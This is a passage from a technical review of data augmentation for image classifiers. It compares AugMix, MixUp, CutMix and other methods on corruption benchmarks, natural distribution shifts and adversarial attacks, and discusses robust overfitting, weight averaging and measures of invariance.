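Distortions applied one after another soon make a picture unrecognisable. AugMix blends the original image with distorted copies of itself, which keeps the variety while leaving the original visible. By default, the original has an average weight of one half. Because AugMix does not mix different images as MixUp does, the label stays the same.

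The program makes two such images from each original, and the network predicts class probabilities for all three. Call the predictions $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their average $M$. The consistency term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far the predictions lie from their average:

$$\text{JS} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{k=0}^{2}\sum_{c} p_k(c)\log\frac{p_k(c)}{M(c)}.$$

With two classes and predictions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.6 for "cat", the average is 0.7 and the consistency term is 0.054. The term is zero when the three predictions are equal, so minimizing it pushes the network to give all three images the same output. The full loss is $\ell(p_0, y) + \lambda\,\text{JS}$, where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the consistency term. The altered copies enter the loss only through this term.

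To keep the test fair, Hendrycks and colleagues removed every operation that overlaps with ImageNet-C, including changes of brightness and contrast, and used no noise or blur. They removed the same operations from AutoAugment, whose search procedure optimizes for clean accuracy. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10, in per cent, averaged over four network architectures.

| Training | Clean error | Error on CIFAR-10-C | Changed answers between frames |
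|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.4 | 29.0 | 4.3 |
| Cutout | 4.9 | 30.2 | 4.9 |
| CutMix | 5.0 | 30.3 | 5.2 |
| AutoAugment | 5.0 | 26.0 | 4.3 |
| MixUp | 5.2 | 23.5 | 3.6 |
| AugMix | 5.1 | 12.5 | 1.6 |

The last column shows how often the network's prediction changes between frames in a companion test, where an image changes slightly from frame to frame, for example by getting brighter. It measures invariance to small disturbances, regardless of whether the predictions are correct. Cutout and CutMix lower clean error but make the networks slightly worse on corrupted images and less stable between frames. MixUp helps on both tests, although it doesn't train for invariance. AugMix more than halves the error on corrupted images.

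Most of AugMix's benefit comes from the variety of its random sequences of operations, which alone cut the CIFAR-10-C error of one of the four architectures from 26.9% to 17.0%. Adding blending lowered the error to 13.1%, and then adding the consistency term lowered it to 11.2%. Combining AugMix with MixUp raised it to 13.3%. On ImageNet, AugMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 80.6 to 68.4 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.4%. The 80.6 baseline is almost four points worse than Hendrycks and Dietterich's figure for a ResNet-50 with the same clean error, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

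Patch Gaussian adds Gaussian noise to a randomly placed square of the image. DeepAugment alters the image by passing it through a network that normally reproduces its input and distorting the network's internal values. Siedel and colleagues therefore class DeepAugment as model-guided rather than rule-based.

### Measuring resemblance

Training operations can resemble a test corruption even when that corruption is excluded from training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained CIFAR-10 networks on single operations blended as in AugMix, then tested them on motion blur. None of the training schemes included motion blur, but geometric operations still lowered the error a great deal, while colour operations did not help. This is probably because several copies of a picture, each shifted slightly sideways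 and overlaid, look much like a picture taken with a moving camera.

To measure such resemblances, Mintun and colleagues represent each transformation by its effect on a trained network. Let $\hat f(x)$ be the list of numbers in the last hidden layer of a network trained on CIFAR-10 with only the usual crops and flips. A transformation $t$ then has the position

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat f(t(x)) - \hat f(x)\big],$$

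which is the average change that it causes in those numbers over a fixed sample of images. Two transformations lie close together if they move the network's features in similar ways, even if their computer code has nothing in common.

The next step is to compare a whole augmentation scheme with a corruption. The obvious choice is the distance between their average positions, but it turns out to predict errors badly. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the distance between the averages grew steadily. The error, however, stayed low until almost no impulse noise was left. A network can evidently learn from rare examples, so what matters is how close the nearest training alteration comes. This is the minimal sample distance:

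$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a, p_c) = \min_{a \in A}\big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\rVert.$$

Here $A$ is a finite sample of alterations from the augmentation scheme $p_a$, and the second term is the average position of the corruption $p_c$. Mintun and colleagues drew 100,000 alterations for each scheme, and one near match among them is enough to make the distance small.

They then formed every subset of nine basic operations, five geometric and four affecting colour, which gave $2^9 = 512$ augmentation schemes. They trained a network with each scheme and calculated the Spearman rank correlation between the networks' errors on CIFAR-10-C and the distances. This correlation is 1 if the two quantities put the schemes in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. It was above 0.6 for 12 of the 15 corruptions.

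Some of the matches are intuitive. Schemes with sideways shifts came closer to motion blur, and schemes with solarising, which inverts bright pixels, came closer to impulse noise, since both add stray bright pixels. Among published methods, Patch Gaussian was close to the noise corruptions and also to frosted-glass blur, which shuffles pixels locally and so resembles noise. Brightness was an exception with a poor correlation, and Mintun and colleagues suspect that their features don't represent it well.

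Broad schemes seem to help mainly because they are more likely to include an operation similar to a given corruption. In a further experiment, adding many operations unlike the corruption to a scheme raised the error slightly, whereas adding a few similar ones lowered it by much more. This is evidence against breadth itself explaining part of the correlation.

Mintun and colleagues also took a network trained without the altered images and used those images only to recompute the averages and spreads with which batch normalisation rescales the network's internal values. Distance and error were still strongly correlated, so part of the benefit may come from this rescaling and not from the network learning new features that ignore the corruption.

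### Ten dissimilar corruptions

If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues wrote 30 new corruptions and kept the ten that lie farthest from ImageNet-C in their feature space. The ten include a checkerboard of hidden squares, concentric waves and scattered sparkles. They set the severities so that a network with ordinary training has about the same average error on these corruptions as on ImageNet-C. They also fixed the selection procedure before looking at how any augmentation performed.

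The next table gives plain error rates for a ResNet-50, in per cent. The last two columns show how many points each method gains over ordinary training. For the two rows with DeepAugment, Mintun and colleagues used the original papers' networks, which were trained somewhat differently.

| Training | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on dissimilar set | Gain on ImageNet-C | Gain on dissimilar set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
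| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 46.6 | 51.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

On ImageNet-C, Patch Gaussian and AugMix look equally good. On the dissimilar set, Patch Gaussian loses seven eighths of its gain over ordinary training, which fits the resemblance account well, since it only adds noise. The broader methods keep between 55% and 65% of their gains.

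This second fact may mean that broad training produces some robustness even to corruptions unlike the training augmentations, or that broad schemes also resemble some of the new corruptions. The results for individual corruptions support the resemblance explanation, at least for AugMix. About 86% of its total gain comes from three of the ten corruptions: scattered dark pixels, concentric waves and a single repeating wave pattern. AugMix lowers the error on dark pixels from 68.6% to 43.2%, but on inverse sparkles only from 76.7% to 76.4%. Mintun and colleagues concede that the dark-pixel corruption is conceptually similar to impulse noise and that their distance measure may have misjudged it.

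The average therefore depends heavily on which corruptions are in the set. Without the dark pixels and the checkerboard, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian have errors of 57.3% and 57.2%, almost the same as the 57.4% for ordinary training. AugMix's error is still about three points lower.

Mintun and colleagues suggest treating the augmentations like a training set and the corruptions like a test set. Both sets are tiny, with around ten augmentation operations and 15 corruptions. Researchers who tune a method on ImageNet-C can easily overfit to it, so they should hold out some dissimilar corruptions for the final test.

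### High and low frequencies

An earlier explanation is based on the kind of detail a corruption destroys. Any picture is a sum of wave patterns. Low frequencies describe gradual changes, such as a bright sky above dark ground, and high frequencies describe changes from one pixel to the next, such as fine texture. Noise has a much larger share of its energy in high frequencies than natural pictures do, and many kinds of blur mainly remove high frequencies. Fog and contrast changes mostly affect low frequencies.

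A network can use either low-frequency or high-frequency detail to classify images. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on heavily filtered pictures. Accuracy exceeded 30% with only low frequencies left, which made the pictures look like blobs of colour, and 50% with only high frequencies left, which people can barely see.

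Yin and colleagues propose that training on noisy images makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones, because noise makes fine detail unreliable. To check this, they added one wave pattern at a time to the test images. An ordinary CIFAR-10 network was sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. A network trained on Gaussian noise was much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. When they added random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network's error was less than half that of the noise-trained one.

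This explains why noise training can help with noise and many blurs but hurt on fog and contrast. The same pattern appears with adversarial training, which trains on small pixel changes chosen to cause errors. It cut a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%. Hendrycks and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern on ImageNet with patches of uniform noise, a relative of Patch Gaussian. The patches lowered the corruption error from 79 to 67 on Gaussian noise but only from 79 to 77 on contrast, and left it at 75 on fog. AugMix, which contains no noise, lowered the error to 65 on Gaussian noise, 58 on contrast and 67 on fog.

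Robustness to fog depends on more than frequency content. Yin and colleagues trained a network on low-frequency random noise with the same average strength at every frequency as the fog corruption. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, but its accuracy on fog fell from 96.1% to 90.9% at the lowest severity and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the highest. Matching the average strength at each frequency does not reproduce how the waves line up, so the noise lacked fog's structure. Mintun and colleagues' distance measure failed to predict AutoAugment's error on fog.

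Both accounts lead to much the same practical advice. Yin and colleagues recommend a varied set of augmentations, and they found that AutoAugment improved accuracy on nearly all of CIFAR-10-C's corruptions. Training with a single augmentation makes the network rely less on the features that augmentation disturbs, but the network may then rely more on features that another corruption affects.

### Photographs from elsewhere

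All of these corruptions are the output of computer programs. For natural shifts, two large studies reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether augmentation helps.

Taori and colleagues, in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020), evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 test conditions. They found that robustness to computed corruptions often carried over little or not at all to natural shifts. Results were generally poor, and the main exception was training on larger and more varied datasets, which helped in several cases. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2021), by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, introduced DeepAugment and reported that augmentation can improve accuracy on real-world shifts and that gains on artificial benchmarks can carry over to them.

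The studies disagree partly because they used different test images. Taori and colleagues' natural test sets include newly collected ImageNet-style photographs and household objects in unusual positions. The later study added artistic renditions of ImageNet classes and photographs with real blur. Augmentation helped when texture or fine image statistics changed, as they do in drawings and blurred pictures, but not with some other shifts, such as a change of country. This fits Mintun and colleagues' proposal that a gain carries over to real images only if the real disturbance resembles the artificial one, though they did not test this on real images.

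The studies also differ somewhat in what they measure. Across ordinary models, accuracy under a natural shift rises fairly regularly with clean accuracy, and Taori and colleagues count as robustness only the accuracy beyond what this trend predicts. Suppose that models with 75% clean accuracy usually score 63% on some new set of photographs, and models with 77% usually score 65%. If an augmentation raises a model's clean accuracy from 75% to 77% and its accuracy on the new photographs from 63% to 65%, it has not made the model more robust by this standard. An engineer who only wants more correct answers may still reasonably care about the two-point gain on the new photographs.

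The findings are compatible. Taori and colleagues' result is a reason not to treat an ImageNet-C score as a forecast of performance on photographs in general, but Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues showed that such a forecast can be correct for some shifts.

*Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tests a different kind of method, but its comparison of artificial and real bad weather gives a sense of the size of the problem. The method selects and reuses the early filters whose output changes least when the image is corrupted. The paper applies it to six networks that label every pixel of a street scene. On artificially corrupted scenes, all six scores rose, by 3.0 to 6.3 points. On photographs taken in real fog, rain, snow and darkness, the changes ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 3.8, and four of the six were within 0.3 points of zero. The network with the largest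 gain on artificial corruptions lost 0.2 points on the real photographs. Darkness is hardly a fair test of a method built around the standard corruptions, but those corruptions do imitate fog, and in fog five networks improved and none got worse.

### When one shortcut replaces another

Natural shifts are hard partly because networks use shortcuts, which are features that go with the right answer in the training images but don't help define the class. Yin and colleagues mention an artificial version of MNIST in which the position of a single pixel reveals the digit. A network can reach high accuracy by relying on that pixel, but it then fails when the pixel disappears. In photographs, the background can be a shortcut, for example when most of the cows in the training images stand on grass.

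An augmentation can break a shortcut by making it unreliable. Replacing the background at random, for example, stops it from helping the network predict the label. But a photograph may offer several shortcuts at once. For their 2023 paper "A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma", Li and colleagues built a dataset of cars in which both the background and a second object correlated with the type of car. Methods that reduced reliance on one could increase reliance on the other. They also found an accidental shortcut in ImageNet, where many pictures of cartons carry a watermark. Adding a similar watermark to other pictures lowered the accuracy of a wide range of models, including large pretrained ones.

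The frequency results follow the same pattern, with low frequencies taking the place of fine detail. In both cases, the augmentation makes the network less sensitive to one feature, as intended. Whether the network also becomes more robust depends on what it uses instead, and an evaluation that tests only the targeted feature will miss that.

### Corruption results since 2025

Recent studies report scores on both ImageNet-C and the dissimilar set. Yang and colleagues' results, which are baselines for their own method, are mean corruption errors, so they can't be compared directly with the plain error rates above. The last column shows results on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of test photographs, with ImageNet-C's corruptions applied.

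| Network and training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar set | Corrupted ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.7 | 79.4 | 83.1 |
| AugMix | 72.8 | 74.8 | 79.6 |
| TrivialAugment | 70.3 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| MixUp | 71.7 | 71.4 | 78.7 |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 66.5 | 66.1 | 73.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base, modern recipe | 53.6 | 53.1 | 63.5 |

The gains carry over to the new photographs almost in full, so they do not depend on the images in ImageNet's validation set. AugMix's gain of 3.9 points on ImageNet-C is much smaller than the 12.2 points that Hendrycks and colleagues reported, possibly because of different training schedules and a stronger baseline.

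MixUp gains 8.0 points on the dissimilar set and 5.0 on ImageNet-C. A simple version of the resemblance account does not easily explain the larger gain on the dissimilar set, because those corruptions do not obviously look like double exposures. Mintun and colleagues left MixUp out of their comparison because its blended labels make the effect of the images hard to isolate.

The modern recipe combines stronger augmentation with better optimisation and improves both scores by more than any single method in the table. It is unclear how much of this improvement comes from augmentation. Architecture also matters, since under such recipes the larger and newer ConvNeXt is about 13 points ahead of the ResNet-50 on both sets.

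Siedel and colleagues' tests on smaller images also show that the ranking of methods depends on the corruptions. On TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, ordinary training gives 24.7% accuracy on the standard corruptions and 31.0% on the dissimilar ones. AugMix does better than MixUp and CutMix together on the standard corruptions (36.1% against 30.3%) but worse on the dissimilar ones (34.0% against 38.2%).

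Random Erasing is a clearer example of an augmentation that resembles the corruptions it helps with. On CIFAR-10 it raises accuracy by only 1.3 points on the standard corruptions but by 7.9 on the dissimilar ones, which include checkerboards and lines that hide parts of the image much as the erased rectangles do.

Combining TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and patches of noise raises accuracy on the standard CIFAR-10 corruptions from 71.6% to 91.7%, on the dissimilar ones from 70.5% to 86.1%, and on clean images from 94.6% to 96.8%. Corruption still lowers accuracy by about five points on the standard set and eleven on the dissimilar one. On TinyImageNet, the same combination reaches 69.2% on clean images but only 40.3% on the standard corruptions and 38.9% on the dissimilar ones.

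Methods that only mix images remain weaker on the standard corruptions. In *S^2-FracMix*, Islam, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) report CIFAR-100-C accuracies of 46.7% for CutMix and 50.6% for FMix. Their method, which blends fractal patterns into parts of an image and also uses MixUp and CutMix, reaches 53.8%. Siedel and colleagues obtained 65.0% with TrivialAugment alone, though on a different network.

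### What augmentation adds to pretrained models

Many engineers now adapt existing models pretrained on large datasets. This pretraining may already provide much of the robustness that augmentation would otherwise add.

Mintun and colleagues tested five networks whose robustness came mainly from other sources, such as more data or a better architecture. From ImageNet-C to the dissimilar set, the change in their error ranged from a 3.4-point fall to a 1.1-point rise, whereas every augmentation method they tested got worse. The best of the five, a large network pretrained on loosely labelled images, had an error of 39.2% on the dissimilar set, compared with 48.3% for DeepAugment with AugMix. The networks differ greatly in size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of data, but the pretrained network's robustness clearly depended less on which set of corruptions was used.

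Siedel and colleagues measured the effect of augmentation directly by training two convolutional networks on TinyImageNet from scratch and fine-tuning a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. They again used TrivialAugment with Random Erasing and noise. The table gives accuracies in per cent, without and then with augmentation.

| Network | Clean | Standard corruptions | Dissimilar corruptions |
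|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt, from scratch | 63.8 → 68.5 | 21.6 → 34.4 | 30.5 → 36.5 |
| DenseNet, from scratch | 60.8 → 67.5 | 21.4 → 38.1 | 28.7 → 37.3 |
| Vision transformer, pretrained | 87.9 → 88.5 | 54.6 → 57.7 | 56.0 → 57.6 |

Augmentation adds 13 to 17 points on the standard corruptions for the networks trained from scratch, but only 3 for the pretrained transformer. This is partly because the transformer has fewer errors left to correct, but augmentation also removes a smaller share of them, about 7% compared with 16% and 21% for the other two networks. Fine-tuning lasted only 20 epochs, and TinyImageNet consists of ImageNet classes, so the pretraining had already covered the task. A model adapted to medical scans or factory parts might gain more.

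For natural shifts, the variety of the pretraining data seems to matter most. In 2022, Fang and colleagues concluded that CLIP is unusually robust to these shifts mainly because its training images are more diverse, not because of the captions or training method. This agrees with the exception that Taori and colleagues found. Photographs from many sources contain real changes of style, place and camera that hand-written operations only partly reproduce.

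However, pretraining on more data has not made models robust to computed disturbances. Saxena and colleagues found that upsampling still reduced the performance of vision-language models. An engineer can reproduce a known disturbance like upsampling exactly, so premise 4 holds by design and training on altered copies remains a plausible remedy.

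## Adversarial attacks: what augmentation adds

Fog and blur occur by chance, whereas an attacker searches for a change to the image that causes an error. Papers on augmentation make two claims about such attacks. One is that training on augmented images makes a network harder to fool, and the other is that augmentation helps when the network also trains on attacked images. Evidence for one claim is of little use in judging the other.

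### How the attacks work

In the usual test on CIFAR-10, the attacker may change each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, by at most 8. Researchers write this limit as $\varepsilon = 8/255$. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the whole allowance in one step and moves every value in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(f(x), y)\big).$$

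Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient at each one and pulling back any value that has moved beyond the limit. If the loss peaks at a change of 4 and has dropped again at 8, FGSM jumps past the peak, while PGD with steps of 2 settles near it. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence: two variants of PGD that adjust their own step size, one attack that looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one that uses the network's outputs but no gradients.

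Robust accuracy is the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack. Like the grid accuracy for rotations, it is only an upper limit on the true worst-case accuracy, and a weak attack puts that limit well above the true value.

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training loop. At each step the program attacks the current network, usually with PGD, and then updates the parameters on the attacked images:

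$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} \ell\big(f_\theta(x+\delta), y\big)\Big].$$

It resembles the worst-of-10 training that Engstrom and colleagues used for rotations, with a gradient search in place of random draws.

### Augmentation without adversarial training

MixUp has the best theoretical case for robustness to attacks, but its gains under one-step attacks almost vanished under multi-step attacks. Researchers still report one-step tests. For example, Islam and colleagues used FGSM, a one-step attack, on CIFAR-100 networks in their paper on S²-FracMix, which blends fractal patterns into parts of an image. PuzzleMix, AutoMix and AdAutoMix use an estimate of the important regions, or a learned rule, to decide how to combine images.

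| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | FGSM error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CutMix | 79.45 | 88.24 |
| FMix | 78.91 | 88.35 |
| AutoMix | 80.02 | 82.67 |
| PuzzleMix | 79.96 | 80.52 |
| AdAutoMix | 81.55 | 75.66 |
| S²-FracMix | 82.74 | 72.52 |

None of these networks is robust. Even the best one fails on 72.52% of images under a weak attack, and the strongest attack within the same limit must do at least as much damage. Differences in clean accuracy don't fully explain the differences under attack. The S²-FracMix network keeps about a third of its clean accuracy under attack, while the CutMix network keeps about 15%.

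The table can't show how many of the remaining correct answers would stay correct under PGD, or whether the ranking would change. It also doesn't state the size of the attack, and it has no row for ordinary training, so it doesn't show that CutMix or FMix helps. Another table in the paper follows a different benchmark and doesn't name its attack. It gives adversarial errors of 97.4% for MixUp, 97.0% for CutMix and 89.2% for S²-FracMix.

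In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) ran a more demanding test with 100 steps of PGD. They suspected that earlier studies had credited new augmentations with gains that came from older ones, because those studies nearly always added MixUp or CutMix to a recipe that already contained flips and crops. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, without adversarial training, using each method alone and then combined with a "classical" mixture of crops, flips, colour changes and rotations. They also varied the share of augmented images from 10% to 100%.

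Used alone, MixUp and CutMix made the networks clearly less robust than no augmentation did, and the damage grew with the share of augmented images. Cutout made them slightly less robust. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues conclude that the newer methods improve robustness only when combined with classical augmentation. But they rate the classical mixture alone as a large improvement and its combinations with MixUp or CutMix as smaller ones, which suggests that adding either one takes away part of the benefit of classical augmentation.

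Even the large improvement applies only to tiny attacks. The main results are for attacks that change pixel values by at most 1/255, and the error on CIFAR-10 still ranges from roughly 60% to 95%. At the standard 8/255, the error is close to 100% for every network, whatever the augmentation. These results don't support using augmentation alone as a defence.

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues also measured something close to local invariance by drawing random points at a fixed distance from each test image and counting how often the network's prediction changed. Networks whose predictions changed more often were also more vulnerable to PGD. In the main CIFAR-10 results, random noise changed at most about 1% of predictions, while PGD fooled the same networks on most images. These rates are not directly comparable because the noise and the attacks differ in size.

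Their explanation is less convincing. They compared augmented images with images built from "non-robust features", patterns that predict the class but mean nothing to people. The nearest neighbour was an image built from non-robust features for 54% of CutMix images, compared with 13% of classically augmented images. But CutMix images were also more often nearest to images built from robust features (30% against 9%), because classically augmented images mostly lie closest to each other. The ratio of non-robust to robust neighbours is 1.8 for CutMix images and 1.5 for classically augmented ones, a much smaller difference.

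### Robust overfitting

Adversarial training does produce robust networks, but it has a clear problem with overfitting, so augmentation might still be useful as an addition to it. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) found that adversarially trained networks get worse if training continues too long. On CIFAR-10, robust error on test images reached a low of 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate (the size of the parameter updates), then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with attacks of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Meanwhile, robust accuracy on the training images kept improving, so premise 3, that what training achieves carries over to new images, failed more and more.

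Augmentation is a standard remedy for overfitting, and Rice and colleagues tried Cutout and MixUp on a smaller network. The simplest alternative is early stopping, which keeps the version of the network that does best on held-out images. With 1,000 held-out images, early stopping gave a robust error of 46.9%, while networks trained to the end with Cutout or MixUp had errors of 48.8% and 49.1%. Both methods slowed the loss of robustness later in training, but combining them with early stopping hardly helped. The lowest errors at any point in training were 46.7% with Cutout and 46.3% with MixUp, compared with 46.7% without them. Adding unlabelled pictures, with labels supplied by an ordinary classifier, helped more and lowered the best error to 40.2%.

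### CutMix with averaged weights

Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, found a use for the slower decline. They kept a running average $\theta'$ of the network's parameters $\theta$ alongside the ordinary ones, updating it after every training step:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \tau\,\theta' + (1-\tau)\,\theta, \qquad \tau = 0.999.$$

At test time they used the averaged parameters. With this value of $\tau$ and their batch size, about half of the average comes from the last seven passes through CIFAR-10. They trained each network for 400 passes, with early stopping, and measured robust accuracy with two of AutoAttack's methods and a third strong attack. Results for a large convolutional network at 8/255, in per cent:

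| Augmentation | Without averaging | With averaging |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42.27 | 49.74 |
| Random crops | 53.66 | 54.44 |
| CutMix | about 52.5 | 57.50 |

CutMix is three points better than random crops with averaging, but without averaging it is no better, as the 2020 results would suggest. Random crops alone add more than 11 points without averaging (see the top row), so the earlier finding that augmentation does not help adversarial training applies only to augmentation beyond crops.

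CutMix beat crops on all six architectures that Rebuffi and colleagues tried, so the improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, even though they trained only two networks per setting. The largest network reached 60.07% robust accuracy, compared with 57.14% for the previous best method, and its clean accuracy also rose from 85.29% to 87.25%. On a ResNet-18, robust accuracy rose by 1.8 points but clean accuracy fell by 2.6.

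Averaging parameters helps because it approximates an ensemble, a group of networks whose predictions are combined. An ensemble improves on its members if they are about equally good but make different mistakes. Rebuffi and colleagues compared three snapshots from one CutMix run and found that their robust accuracies were nearly the same. Of the 10,000 test images, however, each snapshot misclassified an average of 888 that the other two got right. Averaging the predictions of two separately trained CutMix networks raised robust accuracy by 3.82 points. Averaging parameters has a similar effect if the output depends roughly linearly on them over the range being averaged, which Rebuffi and colleagues assume based on earlier work.

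With crops alone, the later snapshots have overfitted, so a long average includes networks that are getting worse. The best $\tau$ for crops was 0.9925, where half of the average's weight comes from about one pass through the data. For CutMix, a longer average was always better.

On this account, adversarial training teaches the network to ignore an attacker's changes, while CutMix delays overfitting long enough for averaging to work. CutMix does improve worst-case robustness, but not through the invariance that people attribute to it.

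### Which augmentations suit adversarial training

MixUp gained only about one point over crops with averaging. It worked best at $\alpha = 0.2$, where most blends are close to one of the originals. Cutout and CutMix worked best with large patches, 20 pixels wide on a 32-pixel image. Rebuffi and colleagues suggest that blending destroys fine local detail, which patches leave intact outside their edges. Tests of single operations fit this idea. Inverting the colours scored 5 to 7 points below the median operation, and reducing the number of brightness levels scored up to 4 points below it. Removing these two operations, along with solarising, from a random mixture raised robust accuracy from 55.46% to 56.51%.

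*What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) argues instead that adversarially trained networks depend mainly on low frequencies, while MixUp and CutMix encourage the use of high ones, so simply adding these augmentations to adversarial training can't help. This may be true of training without averaging, but Rebuffi and colleagues' CutMix results are evidence against it as a general rule.

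The order of augmentation and attack also matters. Pasting a patch over an image after attacking it removes part of the attack, so the network trains on a weaker one. Rebuffi and colleagues found that augmenting first worked significantly better. The frequency study also found that mixing images before the attack made networks more robust than mixing them afterward, but less accurate on clean images. *Efficient and Effective Augmentation Strategy for Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that the attack increases the distance between augmented and plain images in a network's features, and conjectures that complex augmentations can't improve adversarial training unless the method accounts for this shift.

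Premise 1 also matters. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, CutMix raised robust accuracy by only half a point. The pictures often contain several digits, so a pasted patch can easily add or cover one without the soft label reflecting the change.

Li and Spratling argued in 2023 that the right augmentation can help even without averaging. They described augmentations by their diversity and hardness, meaning how difficult the altered images are to learn. *AROID* (2023), which builds on their results, explains that harder images reduce robust overfitting, but that images too hard for the network to fit lower both clean and robust accuracy. The best hardness therefore depends on the network. Li and Spratling's own recipe, IDBH, combines a more varied crop, changes of colour and shape, and random erasing. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline*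 (2023) reports experiments with IDBH in which robust accuracy fell by less than a point between the best and final versions of the network. The drop was 8.2 points in Rice and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment, though the training setups differed.

Evidence on whether diverse augmentations help is mixed. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Long-Tailed Distributions* (2024) studied a version of CIFAR-10 in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Of the single operations tested, only contrast changes improved robustness, but a random mixture of all the operations also improved it, and even those that were harmful alone contributed. In contrast, Rebuffi and colleagues found that removing harmful operations raised robust accuracy. Variety may be more valuable when a class has few images, or the two sets of harmful operations may differ in how much of the image they destroy.

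### Real and generated images

Extra images reduce the need for hand-crafted augmentation. When Rebuffi and colleagues added 500,000 outside images, robust accuracy with random crops rose from 57.14% to 65.88% on their largest network, three times the gain from CutMix alone. Adding CutMix to the extra images then raised accuracy by only 0.7 points. On the smaller network, CutMix lowered robust accuracy from 63.05% to 62.06%, probably because the network was too small to benefit from both CutMix and the extra images.

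Generated images can partly replace real ones. An earlier paper by the same team, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021), reports gains of 2.48 and 4.07 points in two experiments with images from a diffusion model, a type of image generator. Later work used many more such images. Wang and colleagues reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 in 2023 with a better generator, and Bartoldson and colleagues reached about 74% in 2024 by also scaling up the network and training. The best current figure may be higher. Part of the improvement over the 60.07% of 2021 comes from larger models and longer training.

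### Rotations against pixel changes

Adversarial training on pixel changes left Engstrom and colleagues' networks with almost no robustness to rotations. Kamath and colleagues argued in 2021 that there is a trade-off between robustness to rotations and robustness to pixel attacks. In their experiments, training on larger and larger rotations made networks more robust to rotation but steadily less robust to pixel attacks, and adversarial training with larger pixel budgets had the reverse effect.

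This seems to contradict Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' finding that a classical mixture containing rotations improves robustness to pixel attacks. But that mixture also contains crops, flips and colour changes, which may explain the benefit. When Rebuffi and colleagues added only mild rotations to adversarial training, robust accuracy was within half a percentage point of that for the median operation. The conflict that Kamath and colleagues describe may therefore appear only with larger rotations.

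A network can be trained on both pixel changes and spatial changes, such as rotations and shifts. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) found that alternating between the two during training was critical for a good balance. Its best combined network was still less robust than specialised networks in every setting except one, in which the attacker first rotates and shifts the image and then changes its pixels.

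## What trained models turn out to be invariant to

Premise 3 is that if a network learns to give the same answer for a training image and its altered copies, it will also do so for new images. Accuracy tests this only indirectly, because a network can give the same wrong answer for an image and its altered copy. A direct test compares the network's outputs on the two, regardless of the correct answer. The result depends on which outputs one compares and how.

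### Measures of invariance

The simplest measure of invariance is the share of images on which the network's top answer changes when the image is altered. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, report it together with a second measure, the average change in the probability of the class that was on top before the alteration. The two measures can disagree. With two classes, a drop in the probability of "cat" from 0.51 to 0.49 changes the top answer, while a much larger drop from 0.99 to 0.60 does not.

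Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, use a measure that takes in the probabilities of all classes, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs on an image $x$ and on its altered copy $x'$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Big[\sum_c p(c\,|\,x)\,\log\frac{p(c\,|\,x)}{p(c\,|\,x')}\Big].$$

This measure is zero if the probabilities never change. It is 0.0008 and 0.46 for the two cats above, respectively, so it ranks them in the opposite order to the top answer.

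Other measures look inside the network. The second-to-last layer of a classifier turns each image into a list of numbers, its representation, from which the last layer computes the class scores. Bouchacourt and colleagues measure the cosine distance $d$, which depends on the angle between two such lists, from an image's representation $f(x)$ to that of its altered copy $f(Tx)$. A small distance means little if the network places all images close together. They therefore compare it with the distance $b$ between an image and an altered copy of some other, randomly chosen image:

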